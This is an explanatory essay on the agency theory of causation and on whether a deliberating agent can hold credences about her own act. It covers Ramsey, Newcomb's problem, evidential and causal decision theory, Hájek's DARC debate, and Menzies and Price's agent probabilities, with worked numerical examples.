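# Agent-relative credences and the agency theory of causation

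## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The agency theory of causation holds that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. The theory starts from a person deciding what to do, whereas most philosophers of causation have followed David Hume and started from a spectator who watches events of one kind follow events of another. Some of its defenders also hold that a person who is deciding must set aside her evidence about what she will decide, so her degrees of belief, or credences, may properly differ from those of an onlooker with the same information. Such credences are agent-relative. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set down early versions of both ideas, which philosophers still dispute, in a paper he wrote in 1929 that was published posthumously in *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931).

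In *The practical arrow*, the philosopher Huw Price illustrates the two standpoints with a doughnut. He supposes that in Berlin, choosing a certain kind of doughnut may be a sign of a Berlin childhood. An admirer who doesn't know where a woman grew up can sensibly hope that she will choose one, since that would indicate that she grew up there. The woman herself can't sensibly choose the doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin. This is true even if she has forgotten where she grew up and has the same statistics about doughnuts as the admirer, so the difference between them can't just be that she knows her own past and he doesn't.

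### Credence, correlation and intervention

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Ramsey proposed to measure credences by the bets a person would take, and he thought of ordinary life as full of bets: anyone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, set out the formula behind this. If a gamble pays α when p is true and β when p is false, its value to the person is

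P(p) · U(α) + (1 − P(p)) · U(β)

where P gives her credences and U measures how much she values each outcome. Her choices among many such gambles reveal both.

An agent's conditional credence, P(B | A), is her credence in B on the supposition that A. The textbook formula is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Suppose that half the customers in the café grew up in Berlin, that four in five of these take the local doughnut, and that one in five of the others do. Before the woman orders, the admirer's credence that she grew up in Berlin is 0.5. His credence that she did, given that she takes the doughnut, is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

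In this case the childhood helps to cause the choice, so the causal link behind the correlation runs the wrong way for her purposes. Other correlations, which philosophers call spurious, hold between two events when neither causes the other. They usually arise from a common cause, a third event that produces both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the stock example of a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms, but the needle has no effect on the weather.

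Suppose that pressure is low on three days in ten. On those days the needle falls nine times in ten and a storm comes eight times in ten, independently of each other; on the remaining days each happens one time in ten, again independently. Someone who hasn't looked at the barometer should have a credence of 0.31 in a storm, and someone who sees the needle fall should raise it to about 0.66. But someone who already knows that the pressure is low should have a credence of 0.8 whatever the needle does. The common cause C (low pressure) "screens off" A (the falling needle) from B (the storm): P(B | A and C) = P(B | C). Henning Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, points out that an event lying between a cause and its effect screens them off from each other in the same way, so this pattern alone doesn't identify a common cause.

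Now suppose someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, pushes the needle down by hand. The reading then carries no information about the pressure, and the credence in a storm should stay at 0.31. A change that cuts a variable off from its usual causes in this way, so that its value is no longer evidence about them, is called an intervention. Much of the later argument is about whether a person's own choice looks like an intervention to her while she is making it.

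### Two rules for choosing

Decision theorists disagree about whether the admirer's kind of credence should ever guide the person who is choosing. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act with the best expected effects. For an act *a*, the two theories calculate:

EDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

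CDT: U(a) = Σₖ P(k) · u(a, k)

In the EDT formula, *s* runs over possible states of the world, and P(s | a) is an ordinary conditional credence. An act scores well if it indicates good states, whether or not it helps to produce them. In the CDT formula, *k* runs over hypotheses about what the act can't affect, including how outcomes depend causally on what the agent does. Each hypothesis keeps the same weight whichever act the agent considers. Suppose the woman in the café hopes to turn out to be a native Berliner. If she uses her admirer's credences in the EDT formula, taking the doughnut comes out best. Under CDT, that hope has no weight in her choice.

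Few people would follow that advice about doughnuts. The physicist William Newcomb devised a harder case, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that she would take only that box.

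| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she thinks the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice she makes, and values money in proportion to its amount. On EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so EDT favours taking only the opaque box. CDT uses her credence *q* that the million is already there. The opaque box alone is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so CDT favours taking both. Like the childhood in the café example, the prediction lies in the past, and her act is good evidence of it but, on the usual view, has no influence on it.

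### Two claims

Philosophers defend two claims about cases like these, and the claims need separate arguments. One, about deliberation, is that a person who is deciding sets aside the evidence about her own present act. In James Joyce's version, as Liu and Price report it, a rational agent may legitimately ignore such evidence while she deliberates. In a stronger version, which its critic Alan Hájek calls the DARC thesis ("Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences"), she has no credence about the act at all, so there is none for the evidence to change.

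The other claim is that people's thinking about causes, and about what would have happened if things had gone differently, arises from this deliberating stance. This could be a psychological claim about how people acquire the idea of a cause, or a claim about what causal statements mean. Evidence for the psychological claim wouldn't settle what causal statements mean, just as the fact that people may learn about heat by touching hot stoves doesn't make heat a feeling.

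Someone could also accept the claim about deliberation for a reason that undermines the claim about causation. The natural reason for the woman to ignore the link between doughnuts and childhoods when she orders is that eating a doughnut has no effect on where anyone grew up. If that is her reason, she needs the idea of a cause before she can take up the stance, so the idea can't come from the stance. An agency theorist therefore needs a different reason for setting the evidence aside, one that doesn't rely on the idea of a cause.

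### Ramsey's paper of 1929

Ramsey's paper "General Propositions and Causality" is mostly about laws, but he brings in deliberation partway through. He argues that "All men are mortal" expresses a rule for judging, not a huge conjunction of facts about particular men. Anyone who accepts the rule is ready to regard any man they encounter as mortal. Ramsey calls such rules variable hypotheticals and counts causal laws among them. A person can disagree with such a rule by declining to adopt it, but she can't strictly negate it, because it doesn't state a fact.

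When people deliberate, they ask what will happen if they do this or that. An answer of the form "if I do p, q will result" looks like the disjunction "either not-p or q". Ramsey observes that one side of it is "something within our power to make true or false", whereas the speaker of an ordinary disjunction is trying to discover which side is true. Price names these two relations Decision, in which a person tries to fit the world to what she wants or decides, and Enquiry, in which she tries to fit her beliefs to the world.

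Often the answer is only that q would probably result. Ramsey takes this probability to be a degree of belief in q given p, and adds that someone can have it without any definite degree of belief in p, "p not being an intellectual problem". This is hard to reconcile with the textbook formula for conditional credence, which divides by P(A) and so gives no value unless P(A) has one. If he is right, a deliberator must hold her conditional credences about the results of her acts directly, rather than derive them from that formula. He restricts the point to acts she is deciding on now. A person can treat her future conduct as something to find out about ("Shall I be able to keep it up?"), but he adds in a footnote that she can do so only by dissociating her future self.

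The paper's main example is a man who has a cake and doesn't eat it, because he thinks it would make him ill. Ramsey asks how anybody could disagree with him, since the belief he acts on, "either I don't eat it or I'll be ill", is true simply because he doesn't eat it. Before the event, his critics can at least have a different degree of belief that he will be ill given that he eats the cake. Afterwards, everyone agrees that he didn't eat it and wasn't ill, but he still thinks he would have been ill if he had, and they think he wouldn't. Ramsey takes this to be a difference between the general rules that the two sides apply to such cases. He says the same about a human race that has never eaten a strawberry because it has always believed that strawberries cause stomach-ache. When he asks whether it is a fact that these people would have been fine, he answers that "it is a consequence of my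 rule", and that their mistake was never to have experimented.

The account so far gives causation no direction, so Ramsey looks for one by elimination. He starts from the feeling, which he takes everyone to share, that the future is due to the present and the past isn't. Defining the cause as the earlier event seems to miss what people mean by this. The laws that lead from cause to effect may differ from those that lead back, as the second law of thermodynamics suggests, but science discovered such differences by experience, and the difference he is after is supposed to hold a priori. He also rejects the idea that the past is "settled" in the sense that no present event could change anyone's opinion of it, since a person can infer from a wet street that it rained last night. He then narrows the idea from present events in general to the thinker's own decisions. He holds that whatever a person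 now decides, her decision is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event", where "us" means whoever is deciding. Other people, or the same person later, can still treat the decision as evidence about the past.

In the café example, the proposal is that the woman's credence in a Berlin childhood is 0.5 whether she supposes that she takes the doughnut or that she doesn't. Her admirer's credences on the same suppositions are 0.8 and 0.2. Hers may become 0.8 tomorrow, when she looks back on what she ate. She can presumably foresee this while she stands at the counter, and Ramsey doesn't explain why foreseeing it should make no difference to her now. In another footnote, he writes that when two people argue about "if p, will q?" and both doubt whether p, they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue about q on that basis. This adds to the difficulty, because if two onlookers add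 to their stock of knowledge that she takes the doughnut, the Berlin childhood becomes more probable, as it should. The woman must be supposing her act in some other way, or something must block the inference.

Ramsey draws his conclusion about causes from this irrelevance. He says that to claim I can't affect the past is to say something true about my degrees of belief, and the general difference between cause and effect seems to him to arise from the situation of deliberating. A deliberator traces the consequences of her possible acts forward. She can produce A or A′, which would produce B or B′, and although the probabilities of A and B depend on each other, she comes to A first, from her present volition. She extends this picture to other people partly by analogy with herself and partly by bringing their actions under the general category of cause and effect. In a sense, he writes, my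 present action is "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". This fits the rest of the argument if it means that she leaves only her act open for herself to fix and assigns everything else a probability. Ramsey treats only a small part of this account as a priori. People know a priori that they can't affect their own past, but they know by experience that influence spreads no faster than light.

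Ramsey's paper therefore states the claim about deliberation fairly completely but gives hardly any argument for it. His claim about causation is narrower than the modern agency theory. He says the rules that make up causal laws apply to any hypothetical event, human or not, and he traces only the difference between cause and effect to deliberation. His account also leaves a gap, which Price emphasizes. In physics, a present act is evidentially linked to earlier events as well as later ones, so the account needs to explain why a deliberator drops the links to the past and keeps those to the future. We may not be able to draw much more from the text, because G. E. Moore warned in his preface to the collection that Ramsey wrote these last notes chiefly for himself.

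### Handles, recipes and determinism

When Price and Peter Menzies named the agency theory in 1993, they credited it to R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and Georg Henrik von Wright and, as Price recalls, only tentatively to Ramsey. Their caution about Ramsey makes sense, because the other three tied causes to what people can do and left out degrees of belief.

Collingwood, a philosopher of history writing in 1938 and 1940, thought that "cause" had several senses. In the sense used in practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, a cause is something people can produce or prevent, and by which they can produce or prevent something else. In this sense, saying that mosquito bites cause malaria implies that people can prevent malaria by preventing bites. He claimed that a clinician who announced the cause of a disease but could offer no treatment would be "denounced as a sham". He concluded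 that causes vary from person to person, depending on what each can do. Strandin finds this less radical than it sounds, because the conditions on which an effect depends are the same for everybody, and a person's powers only determine which of them she calls the cause.

In 1955 Gasking argued that time order can't explain why causation has a direction, and he proposed to explain it through manipulation instead. Iron glows because it is hot, yet it becomes hot and starts to glow at the same time. Gasking's explanation was that people have a general technique for making things hot, which also makes iron glow, but no general technique for making things glow. On his view, a causal statement is essentially a recipe. He extended this account to causes that people can't produce. A melting ice cap, for example, can cause the sea to rise because people can produce events of the same sort on a small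 scale. But Strandin puts Gasking's conditions into logical notation and shows that they prevent any effect from also being a cause, which rules out every causal chain. The direction also comes from those logical conditions, not from any special feature of manipulation.

In his 1971 version of the theory, von Wright held that p is a sufficient cause of q if I could bring about q, provided I could do p. The obvious objection is that "bring about" and "do" are already causal terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he replied that an action doesn't cause its own result. If the window doesn't open, nobody has opened it, so the link between opening a window and its being open is logical. This answers the objection only for the first step, because the link between the open window and the cooler room is still causal. For events beyond human control, such as the eruption that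 destroyed Pompeii, he divided the event into parts that people could in principle bring about, such as a stone falling on a man's head.

All of these accounts treat a cause as something that, in the right circumstances, guarantees its effect. This is partly due to the rival theories of the time, which explained an event by deducing it from earlier conditions and a strict law. In a deterministic system the deduction also runs backwards, from effect to cause, and Gasking introduced manipulation to break that symmetry. The idea of a recipe encourages the same assumption, since we naturally think of a recipe as either working or failing. But smoking raises the chance of lung cancer without guaranteeing it, so a theory of guaranteed results can't count it as a cause. Such a theory doesn't involve credences either, so the question of whether the woman in the café may treat her own choice as evidence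 doesn't arise. The question returns with Menzies and Price, who replaced the guarantee with an agent probability, the probability of B if the agent freely brings about A.

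## Can you hold evidence-based credences about an act while deciding on it?

Suppose the woman in the café has taken the local doughnut on seven of her last ten visits. A waiter who has noticed this can reasonably have a credence of 0.7 that she will take one today. According to the DARC thesis ("Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences"), she can't rationally have a reflexive credence, which is a credence about her own act, while she is making up her mind. The thesis covers only the act she is deciding on now, so she can have a credence about next week's order, and she could have had one about today's order yesterday.

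Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), gave the thesis this name in order to attack it. He counts Price among its defenders, along with Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. Spohn argued in 1977 that act credences play no role in a decision, because a person who is choosing asks what each act would lead to and how much she would like it, then takes the act she likes best, however likely she was to take it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, states the thesis more exactly, saying that an agent may be certain that she will perform one of the acts open to her but should assign no probability to any narrower claim about which one.

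Spohn and Levi also argue from betting. If a credence is the rate at which a person would bet, the woman's response to a bet on her own order should reveal her act credence. But she can win a bet that she will order the doughnut just by ordering it, so her response shows only how much she wants the prize. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), replied that credences and betting rates sometimes differ, and Hájek gives the example of a man who becomes less likely to fall asleep once he stands to win a million dollars for doing so.

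Levi also worries that act credences would make the rules of rational choice vacuous. He thinks an agent who had them would have to be certain of choosing rationally, so irrational acts would no longer be serious possibilities for her and the rules would exclude nothing. Hájek answers that she can be sure of choosing the best act without yet knowing which act that is, and that she finds out by deliberating. He also doubts that a rational person must be certain of her own rationality.

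### Hájek's objections

If the DARC thesis is true, there are propositions to which a rational agent assigns no credence, and Hájek points out that much of the theory of credence fails for such propositions. Suppose G is one of them, and the agent is offered a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 if G is true. The agent should take it. But the ticket's expected utility is the agent's credence in G multiplied by the value of the prize, which is undefined if the agent has no credence in G.

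The thesis also conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences. Under this rule, a person who learns E should set her new credence in X equal to her old conditional credence P(X | E). Suppose the woman walks to the café with a credence of 0.7 that she will take the doughnut. Under the thesis, this credence vanishes when she starts to deliberate, although she has learned nothing. She has a credence again when she finishes, and neither change is a case of conditionalization.

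A related principle, Reflection, requires a person's credence now to equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. Hájek imagines a diner who will choose between red and white wine at seven o'clock. In the afternoon he has a credence of 1/2 that he will choose red, which the thesis permits. But he knows that at seven he will be deliberating and will have no credence about it, so there is no later credence for his present one to equal.

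The gaps also spread. A man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry would give him the same credence that he will go, so the thesis forbids him both. Weaker correlations have a similar effect, as the café shows. The admirer's credence in a Berlin childhood is 0.8 if the woman takes the doughnut and 0.2 if she doesn't. If she accepts those figures and also has a credence of 0.5 that she grew up in Berlin, her credence *x* that she will take the doughnut must satisfy

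0.8*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.5

and so *x* is 0.5. To avoid having an act credence, she must either give up her credence about where she grew up or reject the conditional figures. Ramsey's claim that a present decision is irrelevant to the past, for the person making it, amounts to rejecting the figures.

In another of Hájek's cases, you read a detailed file about someone who faces a decision, and you form credences about what that person will do. Then you discover that the person is you. It would be odd if your credences disappeared at that moment. The problem is worse if the file describes two people and you are unsure which one you are. Even if you are 99.9 per cent sure that you are the first, the only safe way to obey the thesis is to have no credences about either person's choice.

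Hájek's most direct objection to the thesis is that the woman can have more evidence about what she will order than the onlookers do. She can know everything the waiter knows about her past orders, and she may also notice a slight inclination towards the doughnut that nobody else can detect. Price had argued that a deliberating agent has a special authority about her own act which overrides other people's predictions. Hájek replies that if she has this authority, the onlookers are the ones who should lack credences, since they lack her information.

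### Gaps in any slow reasoner

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, begin their reply with an example about Miss Marple. Until lunchtime she was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. A constable who now reports that she is 75 per cent confident is misleading his superiors, but he has no better number to give them, because her credence is in suspense until she finishes.

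Liu and Price apply Hájek's objections to this case. Marple's credence is suspended and later resumes, and neither change is conditionalization, because she is still conditionalizing in the garden while it is suspended. If she knew before lunch that she would spend the afternoon reconsidering, a literal reading of Reflection would imply that she had no credence that morning either. Other credences are affected too. If she thinks a guilty butler would strike again, she has no settled credence about a second murder. And if she suddenly realizes that the butler is a man she once saw trying on a bowler hat, her credence that *that* man is a murderer, until then close to zero, is also suspended.

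This seems a good answer to the charge that gaps are disastrous. Conditionalization and Reflection describe a reasoner who takes no time to think, and anyone who does take time will sometimes violate them. But it is a weaker argument for the DARC thesis. Liu and Price concede that a model of Marple could retain the 75 per cent figure, marked as out of date, and that whether to call this record a credence is partly a choice of words. Marple's case also differs from the café case because she has found new evidence, while the woman at the counter may have found none. Finally, the gap would be negligible for a quick enough thinker.

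To find out whether choosing produces gaps of its own, Liu and Price imagine two creatures that move left or right at random. Partial Dice Head tosses an internal coin. It can think while the coin is in the air, and if it knows the coin is fair, it has a credence of 0.5 in each direction. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its whole processor and tosses that. It can't consider any evidence about the result until something plugs the processor back in. If choosing absorbs people's attention this completely, they can't weigh evidence about what they will choose while they are choosing.

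That would make the thesis true of human beings only because of how they happen to be built, and a phone that continuously forecast its owner's choices could make up for the limitation. It is also doubtful that lack of attention removes a credence, since, as Hájek observes, people have credences they aren't attending to, just as they have beliefs they aren't thinking about. Liu and Price turn to the philosopher Richard Moran for a stronger reason.

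### Two ways of knowing your own mind

If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you search your memory. But if she asks whether you believe that it is raining now, you consider whether it is raining rather than investigate your beliefs. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran calls this feature of first-person thought "transparency", a term he takes from the philosopher Roy Edgley. You look through the question about your belief to a question about the weather.

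Moran explains transparency by distinguishing two enquiries. In a theoretical enquiry, a person tries to describe a state of mind correctly, whether her own or somebody else's. In a deliberative enquiry, she makes up her mind. When she asks what she now believes, the question becomes "What am I to believe?", and she answers it by considering what is true. Moran thinks nobody could do without the deliberative enquiry. Someone who treated all her thoughts only as data about herself would never make a judgement, so she would have no judgements to treat as data.

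He extends the point to action. A person who asks what she is about to do normally answers by considering what is worth doing. Her answer gives her knowledge about herself, which she can share with others, but she reaches it by deciding. Liu and Price propose that the defensible core of the DARC thesis is this practical case of transparency.

Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. On the first morning, the proprietor asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. His answer about today is an order she can charge him for, while his answer about tomorrow is only a forecast. For a week, his forecasts turn out wrong. Exasperated, she asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. If he takes the second half of her question as a request for a forecast, he must treat himself as an object of study while deciding what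 to order. If he takes it in the normal way, she has asked him the same thing twice.

Transparency excludes what Liu and Price call "reflective, theoretical, evidence-based credence" about an act while the agent is deliberating about it. The guest may still have an evidence-based credence about tomorrow's toast, and he may remember what he predicted last night. If he has tentatively settled on toast, he may be fairly confident that he will order it, since this confidence comes from deliberating. The phone in his pocket may also forecast his order, but Liu and Price say the phone is not part of the agent, because it bears no responsibility for the decision.

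They can now answer Hájek's objection about evidence. The woman in the café does have a source of knowledge that the waiter lacks, because she can settle the question by deciding. While she is deciding, she sets aside the source he relies on. The same answer applies to the reader of the file. When you find out that the person in it is you, the question "What will this person do?" becomes "What am I to do?", which you can't answer from your old credences.

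I expect a critic to question the word "annihilates". The guest could reply, "I've turned it down six days running, so probably not." The proprietor still wouldn't know whether to make toast, but the reply might be true and well supported, and the guest might believe it. The example shows that evidence about the guest's habits can't replace a decision, but not that he has no credence based on that evidence. Liu and Price can exclude the credence by using "agent" only for whatever takes responsibility for the decision, and they admit that the thesis fails on broader uses of the word.

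Transparency has one advantage for an agency theorist, who needs a reason for setting evidence aside that doesn't already rely on the idea of a cause. Moran distinguishes two kinds of question without mentioning causes. This is enough only if "settling a question by deciding" can be explained without saying that the decision causes the act.

### Joyce's self-supporting beliefs

In a 2002 reply to Levi, James Joyce appears to defend the opposite view. He holds that an agent can't decide without having beliefs about what she will do. Following the philosopher David Velleman, he treats an intention as partly a self-fulfilling belief about one's own decision. If the woman becomes certain that she has decided on the doughnut, then she has. Her belief will supply its own evidence whichever way she decides, so her earlier evidence doesn't oblige her to believe one thing or the other. Velleman calls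 this "epistemic freedom". She also believes that her decision will be effective, so her confidence that she has decided to take the doughnut makes her confident that she will take it.

In this model, her confidence rises and falls with how good the act looks. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a simple version of the process, which he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms:

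new P(a) = old P(a) × U(a) / U(status quo)

Here U(a) is the expected utility of the act, which must be positive, and U(status quo) is the average expected utility of all her options, weighted by her current act credences. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 to her and a croissant 4. If she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, the average is 5, and her credence in taking the doughnut rises to 0.6, then to about 0.69, then 0.77, and on towards 1. Suppose instead that she starts at 0.1, because her record shows that she rarely orders doughnuts. Each step still multiplies the odds in favour of the doughnut by 1.5, so her record delays her decision by a few steps but doesn't change it, as long as the two utilities stay fixed.

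Joyce therefore agrees with Levi that it is "always fallacious" to conclude that one should perform an act because one is likely, or unlikely, to perform it. The formula for causal decision theory supports this, since it doesn't include the agent's credence that she will perform the act.

This is why Liu and Price, in their paper on Ramsey and Joyce, consider the dispute with Levi largely verbal. Ramsey's model separates intentions from beliefs, and a belief about the act comes only after the intention. Joyce counts part of the intention as a belief. When Levi denies that a deliberating agent can predict her act, he means a prediction from ordinary evidence, and Joyce agrees that such evidence doesn't bind her. Levi grants that an agent could coherently have act credences, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Joyce also calls them "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory",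 though he thinks they help to explain how decisions cause actions.

Even so, Levi draws conclusions that Joyce can't accept. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has a credence *q* that the predictor forecast "opaque box only", and a credence of, say, 0.99 that she will do whatever he forecast. Her credence that she will take only the opaque box must then be 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*). Levi concludes that the problem isn't a proper decision problem, and that causal and evidential decision theory are both in trouble wherever they disagree. These conclusions couldn't follow if he and Joyce differed only about words. An agency theorist also has a reason to prefer Levi's wording. Joyce's agent believes that her decision will cause her act, so she already has the idea of a cause and can't get it from deliberating in the way Joyce describes.

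Joyce's "always" may also be too strong. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes Bob, who enjoys doing the opposite of what anyone predicts. If Bob has predicted that he will stay at home, it doesn't seem fallacious for him to go out for that reason. Liu and Price consider the reverse case, a man who does what he predicted because he wants to prove himself right. They reply that his reason is that he made the prediction, and that someone who no longer held the credence could have the same reason. Their reply works for Bob too, as long as he enjoys defying a prediction that has already been made.

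### Hard resolutions and confident predictions

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek's examples of wine, toast and doughnuts hide the real difficulty, because someone who decides to have toast will nearly always have it. She borrows a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which a woman is thinking of running a marathon. It will take months of training, and she has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes that she will keep this one, she believes against her evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, her resolution seems insincere. Avoiding the problem by never resolving to do difficult things would mean giving up marriage vows and attempts to stop smoking.

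Vavova compares this with a marathon that allots places by lottery. The same woman would certainly do the training, but has a 30 per cent chance of a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but the woman can decide to keep training and can't decide to win a lottery. If she thinks of giving up as something that may happen to her, like drawing a losing ticket, she is mistaken about what is up to her, and the mistake may lead her to give up. But a smoker who ignores how often smokers relapse will probably try to quit without any help, and fail. Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but does not eliminate it. The agent should use her record as evidence of how difficult the act is and plan accordingly.

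Vavova sketches two credences the runner might have. First, the runner might accept that her objective chance of success is 30 per cent but have a higher credence that she will succeed, because the outcome is up to her. Vavova admits that this violates the widely accepted principle that credences should match known chances. It also looks a lot like ordinary optimism, since the people who broke their resolutions in the past were free to keep them too. Second, the runner might stay at 30 per cent but regard that figure as less secure than the lottery's. This seems easier to defend, and it leaves her with an evidence-based act credence while she decides.

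Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft written for a meeting of the Aristotelian Society, goes further in allowing the two to coexist. She describes two ways to form a view of one's own future. A tennis player may come to expect to lose a match by concluding it from the evidence or by deciding to lose. When predicting, the player asks *whether she will* lose, as she could ask about any player, and looks for signs that her opponent is stronger. When deciding, she asks *whether to* lose and looks for reasons to throw the match. Evidence that she will lose, however strong, does not amount to a decision to lose.

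Many philosophers say that prediction and decision belong to different standpoints, which nobody can occupy at once. Hieronymi rejects this metaphor because of what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. In one, someone is wondering whether to adopt a child. A close friend is sure that she will, and because she trusts the friend's judgement, she is confident of it too. But she hasn't decided, because the reasons her friend expects to persuade her haven't persuaded her yet. As they begin to persuade her, she doesn't need to suspend her confidence in the forecast. If anything, she has more reason to think that her friend knows her well.

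Hieronymi argues that deciding is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, whether or not the outcome is certain. This is her answer to the objection that it makes no sense to decide about something already certain. Someone with a 30 per cent chance of developing an untreatable genetic illness is uncertain whether she will get it, but has nothing to decide. The adoption may be practically certain, yet it will happen only if the woman decides on it.

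The adoption case is strong evidence against any version of the DARC thesis on which the credence itself disappears. The woman has an act credence based on testimony while she is still deliberating. Liu and Price could say that she stops relying on the forecast at the moment of choice. That seems right, but she can stop relying on the forecast and still believe it.

Hieronymi also discusses predictions that do give people reasons to act. In Stephen White's example, Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later. If he tells it now to amuse a popular crowd, reasoning that he would have told it anyway, he behaves badly. If he tells it now because the leak would do his friend far more harm later, he may be making the best of a known weakness. In both versions, he uses a prediction about what he will do later to decide what to do now. Neither Levi nor Price objects to such predictions.

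### How much of the dispute is about words?

Much of this dispute is verbal. Whether a deliberating agent has a credence about her act depends on whether an old estimate still counts once she has stopped relying on it, and on whether an intention is a kind of belief. Liu and Price are right that people can settle these questions either way without disagreeing about how anyone decides. But if "credence" has its usual meaning, an estimate that a person holds whether or not she is attending to it, then the runner and the prospective parent both have evidence-based credences about their acts while they deliberate, and the DARC thesis is false.

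The claim that survives is that an agent's evidence-based credence that she will do something does not help justify her choice to do it. Hájek argues against the thesis but not against this claim, which Levi and Joyce both accept. The fact that the woman has taken the doughnut on seven visits out of ten is no reason for her to take it today, though the fact that she enjoyed it each time may be.

The claim is about the credence itself. The same evidence can still matter because of something else it indicates, which for the runner is how hard the training will be. In his 2009 talk, Joyce analyses a more troublesome case, devised by the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. She has a credence of 0.3 that she has a brain lesion that would make her miss. Seventy per cent of people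 with the lesion shoot in this situation, and 10 per cent of people without it do. At the outset, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4. But given that she shoots, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.21 / 0.28, or 0.75, and with that credence shooting would be worth −5. The more confident she becomes that she will shoot, the more reason she has to think she would miss.

Joyce argues that the agent shouldn't act on her first calculation, because it leaves out evidence about what shooting would cause. She should wait until her credences stop changing, which happens when her credence in the lesion is 0.5 and the two options are equally good. He describes two ways of reaching this point. If she holds fixed what her act indicates about the lesion, she ends with a credence of 0.6 that she will shoot. If she holds fixed how strongly the lesion disposes people to shoot, she ends with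 0.4. He leans towards the second but says he has no principled argument against the first.

That choice concerns what an agent may infer about the world from her own decision, so it isn't just verbal. The claim about justification doesn't settle it, because the woman in the café can agree that her habits give her no reason to order the doughnut and still have a credence of 0.8 that, if she orders it, she grew up in Berlin.

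## How are causes separated from mere correlations from an agent's point of view?

The admirer is right to have a credence of 0.8 that the woman grew up in Berlin, given that she takes the doughnut, but Menzies and Price think she should base her decision on a different probability. "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993) introduced the agent probability, P_A(B), which is the probability that B would hold if the agent chose to bring about A. The agent assesses it from her own standpoint, supposing that A comes about "ab initio [from the beginning], as a free act of the agent concerned", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For the woman in the café, it should match the 0.5 that Ramsey's proposal gave her.

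### From means to causes

Menzies and Price use agent probabilities to define a means, and then use means to define a cause. A is a means to B if and only if

P_A(B) > P_notA(B)

In the agency theory's definition of a cause, A is an "effective means" of bringing about B exactly when B is more probable if the agent freely brings about A than if she freely refrains.

The inequality comes from expected utility. Imagine an agent who cares about nothing except B, so that A itself costs her nothing. She assigns utility *u* to B and a lower utility *v* to its absence. Her two options are then worth

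U(A) = P_A(B) · u + (1 − P_A(B)) · v

U(not-A) = P_notA(B) · u + (1 − P_notA(B)) · v

and the difference between them is

U(A) − U(not-A) = (P_A(B) − P_notA(B)) · (u − v)

Since *u* is greater than *v*, she should prefer A exactly when P_A(B) is greater than P_notA(B). How much she wants B affects how strongly she prefers one option, but not which one she prefers. Real people care about other things too, so they often decline an effective means, such as burning down a house to warm it.

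The Stanford Encyclopedia states the test slightly differently, comparing P_A(B) with the ordinary probability of B. The two versions usually agree, but they can disagree. Suppose that half the patients in a hospital have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. A drug lowers the chance of recovery from 0.6 to 0.2 in severe cases and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 in mild ones. The doctors have misunderstood this and give the drug only to the severe cases, so half of all patients recover. If they gave it to everyone, 55 per cent would recover, which is better than the present rate. But if they gave it to no one, 70 per cent would recover. The derivation shows that someone choosing a policy needs to compare treating everyone with treating no one.

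### A new history for the needle

Price had proposed the underlying idea two years earlier, in "Agency and Probabilistic Causality" (1991). Probabilistic theories of causation start from the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect. They need more than this, because if A raises the probability of B then B also raises the probability of A, and because the effects of a common cause raise each other's probability. Hans Reichenbach dealt with common causes by requiring that no earlier event screen A off from B, that is, make A irrelevant to the probability of B. He settled the direction by requiring the cause to come first. Nancy Cartwright objected that nobody can apply such tests correctly without already knowing some causes, and argued that we need causal knowledge to distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones. Price accepted the link between causation and effective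 strategies, but he took the idea of an effective strategy as basic and tried to derive causation from it.

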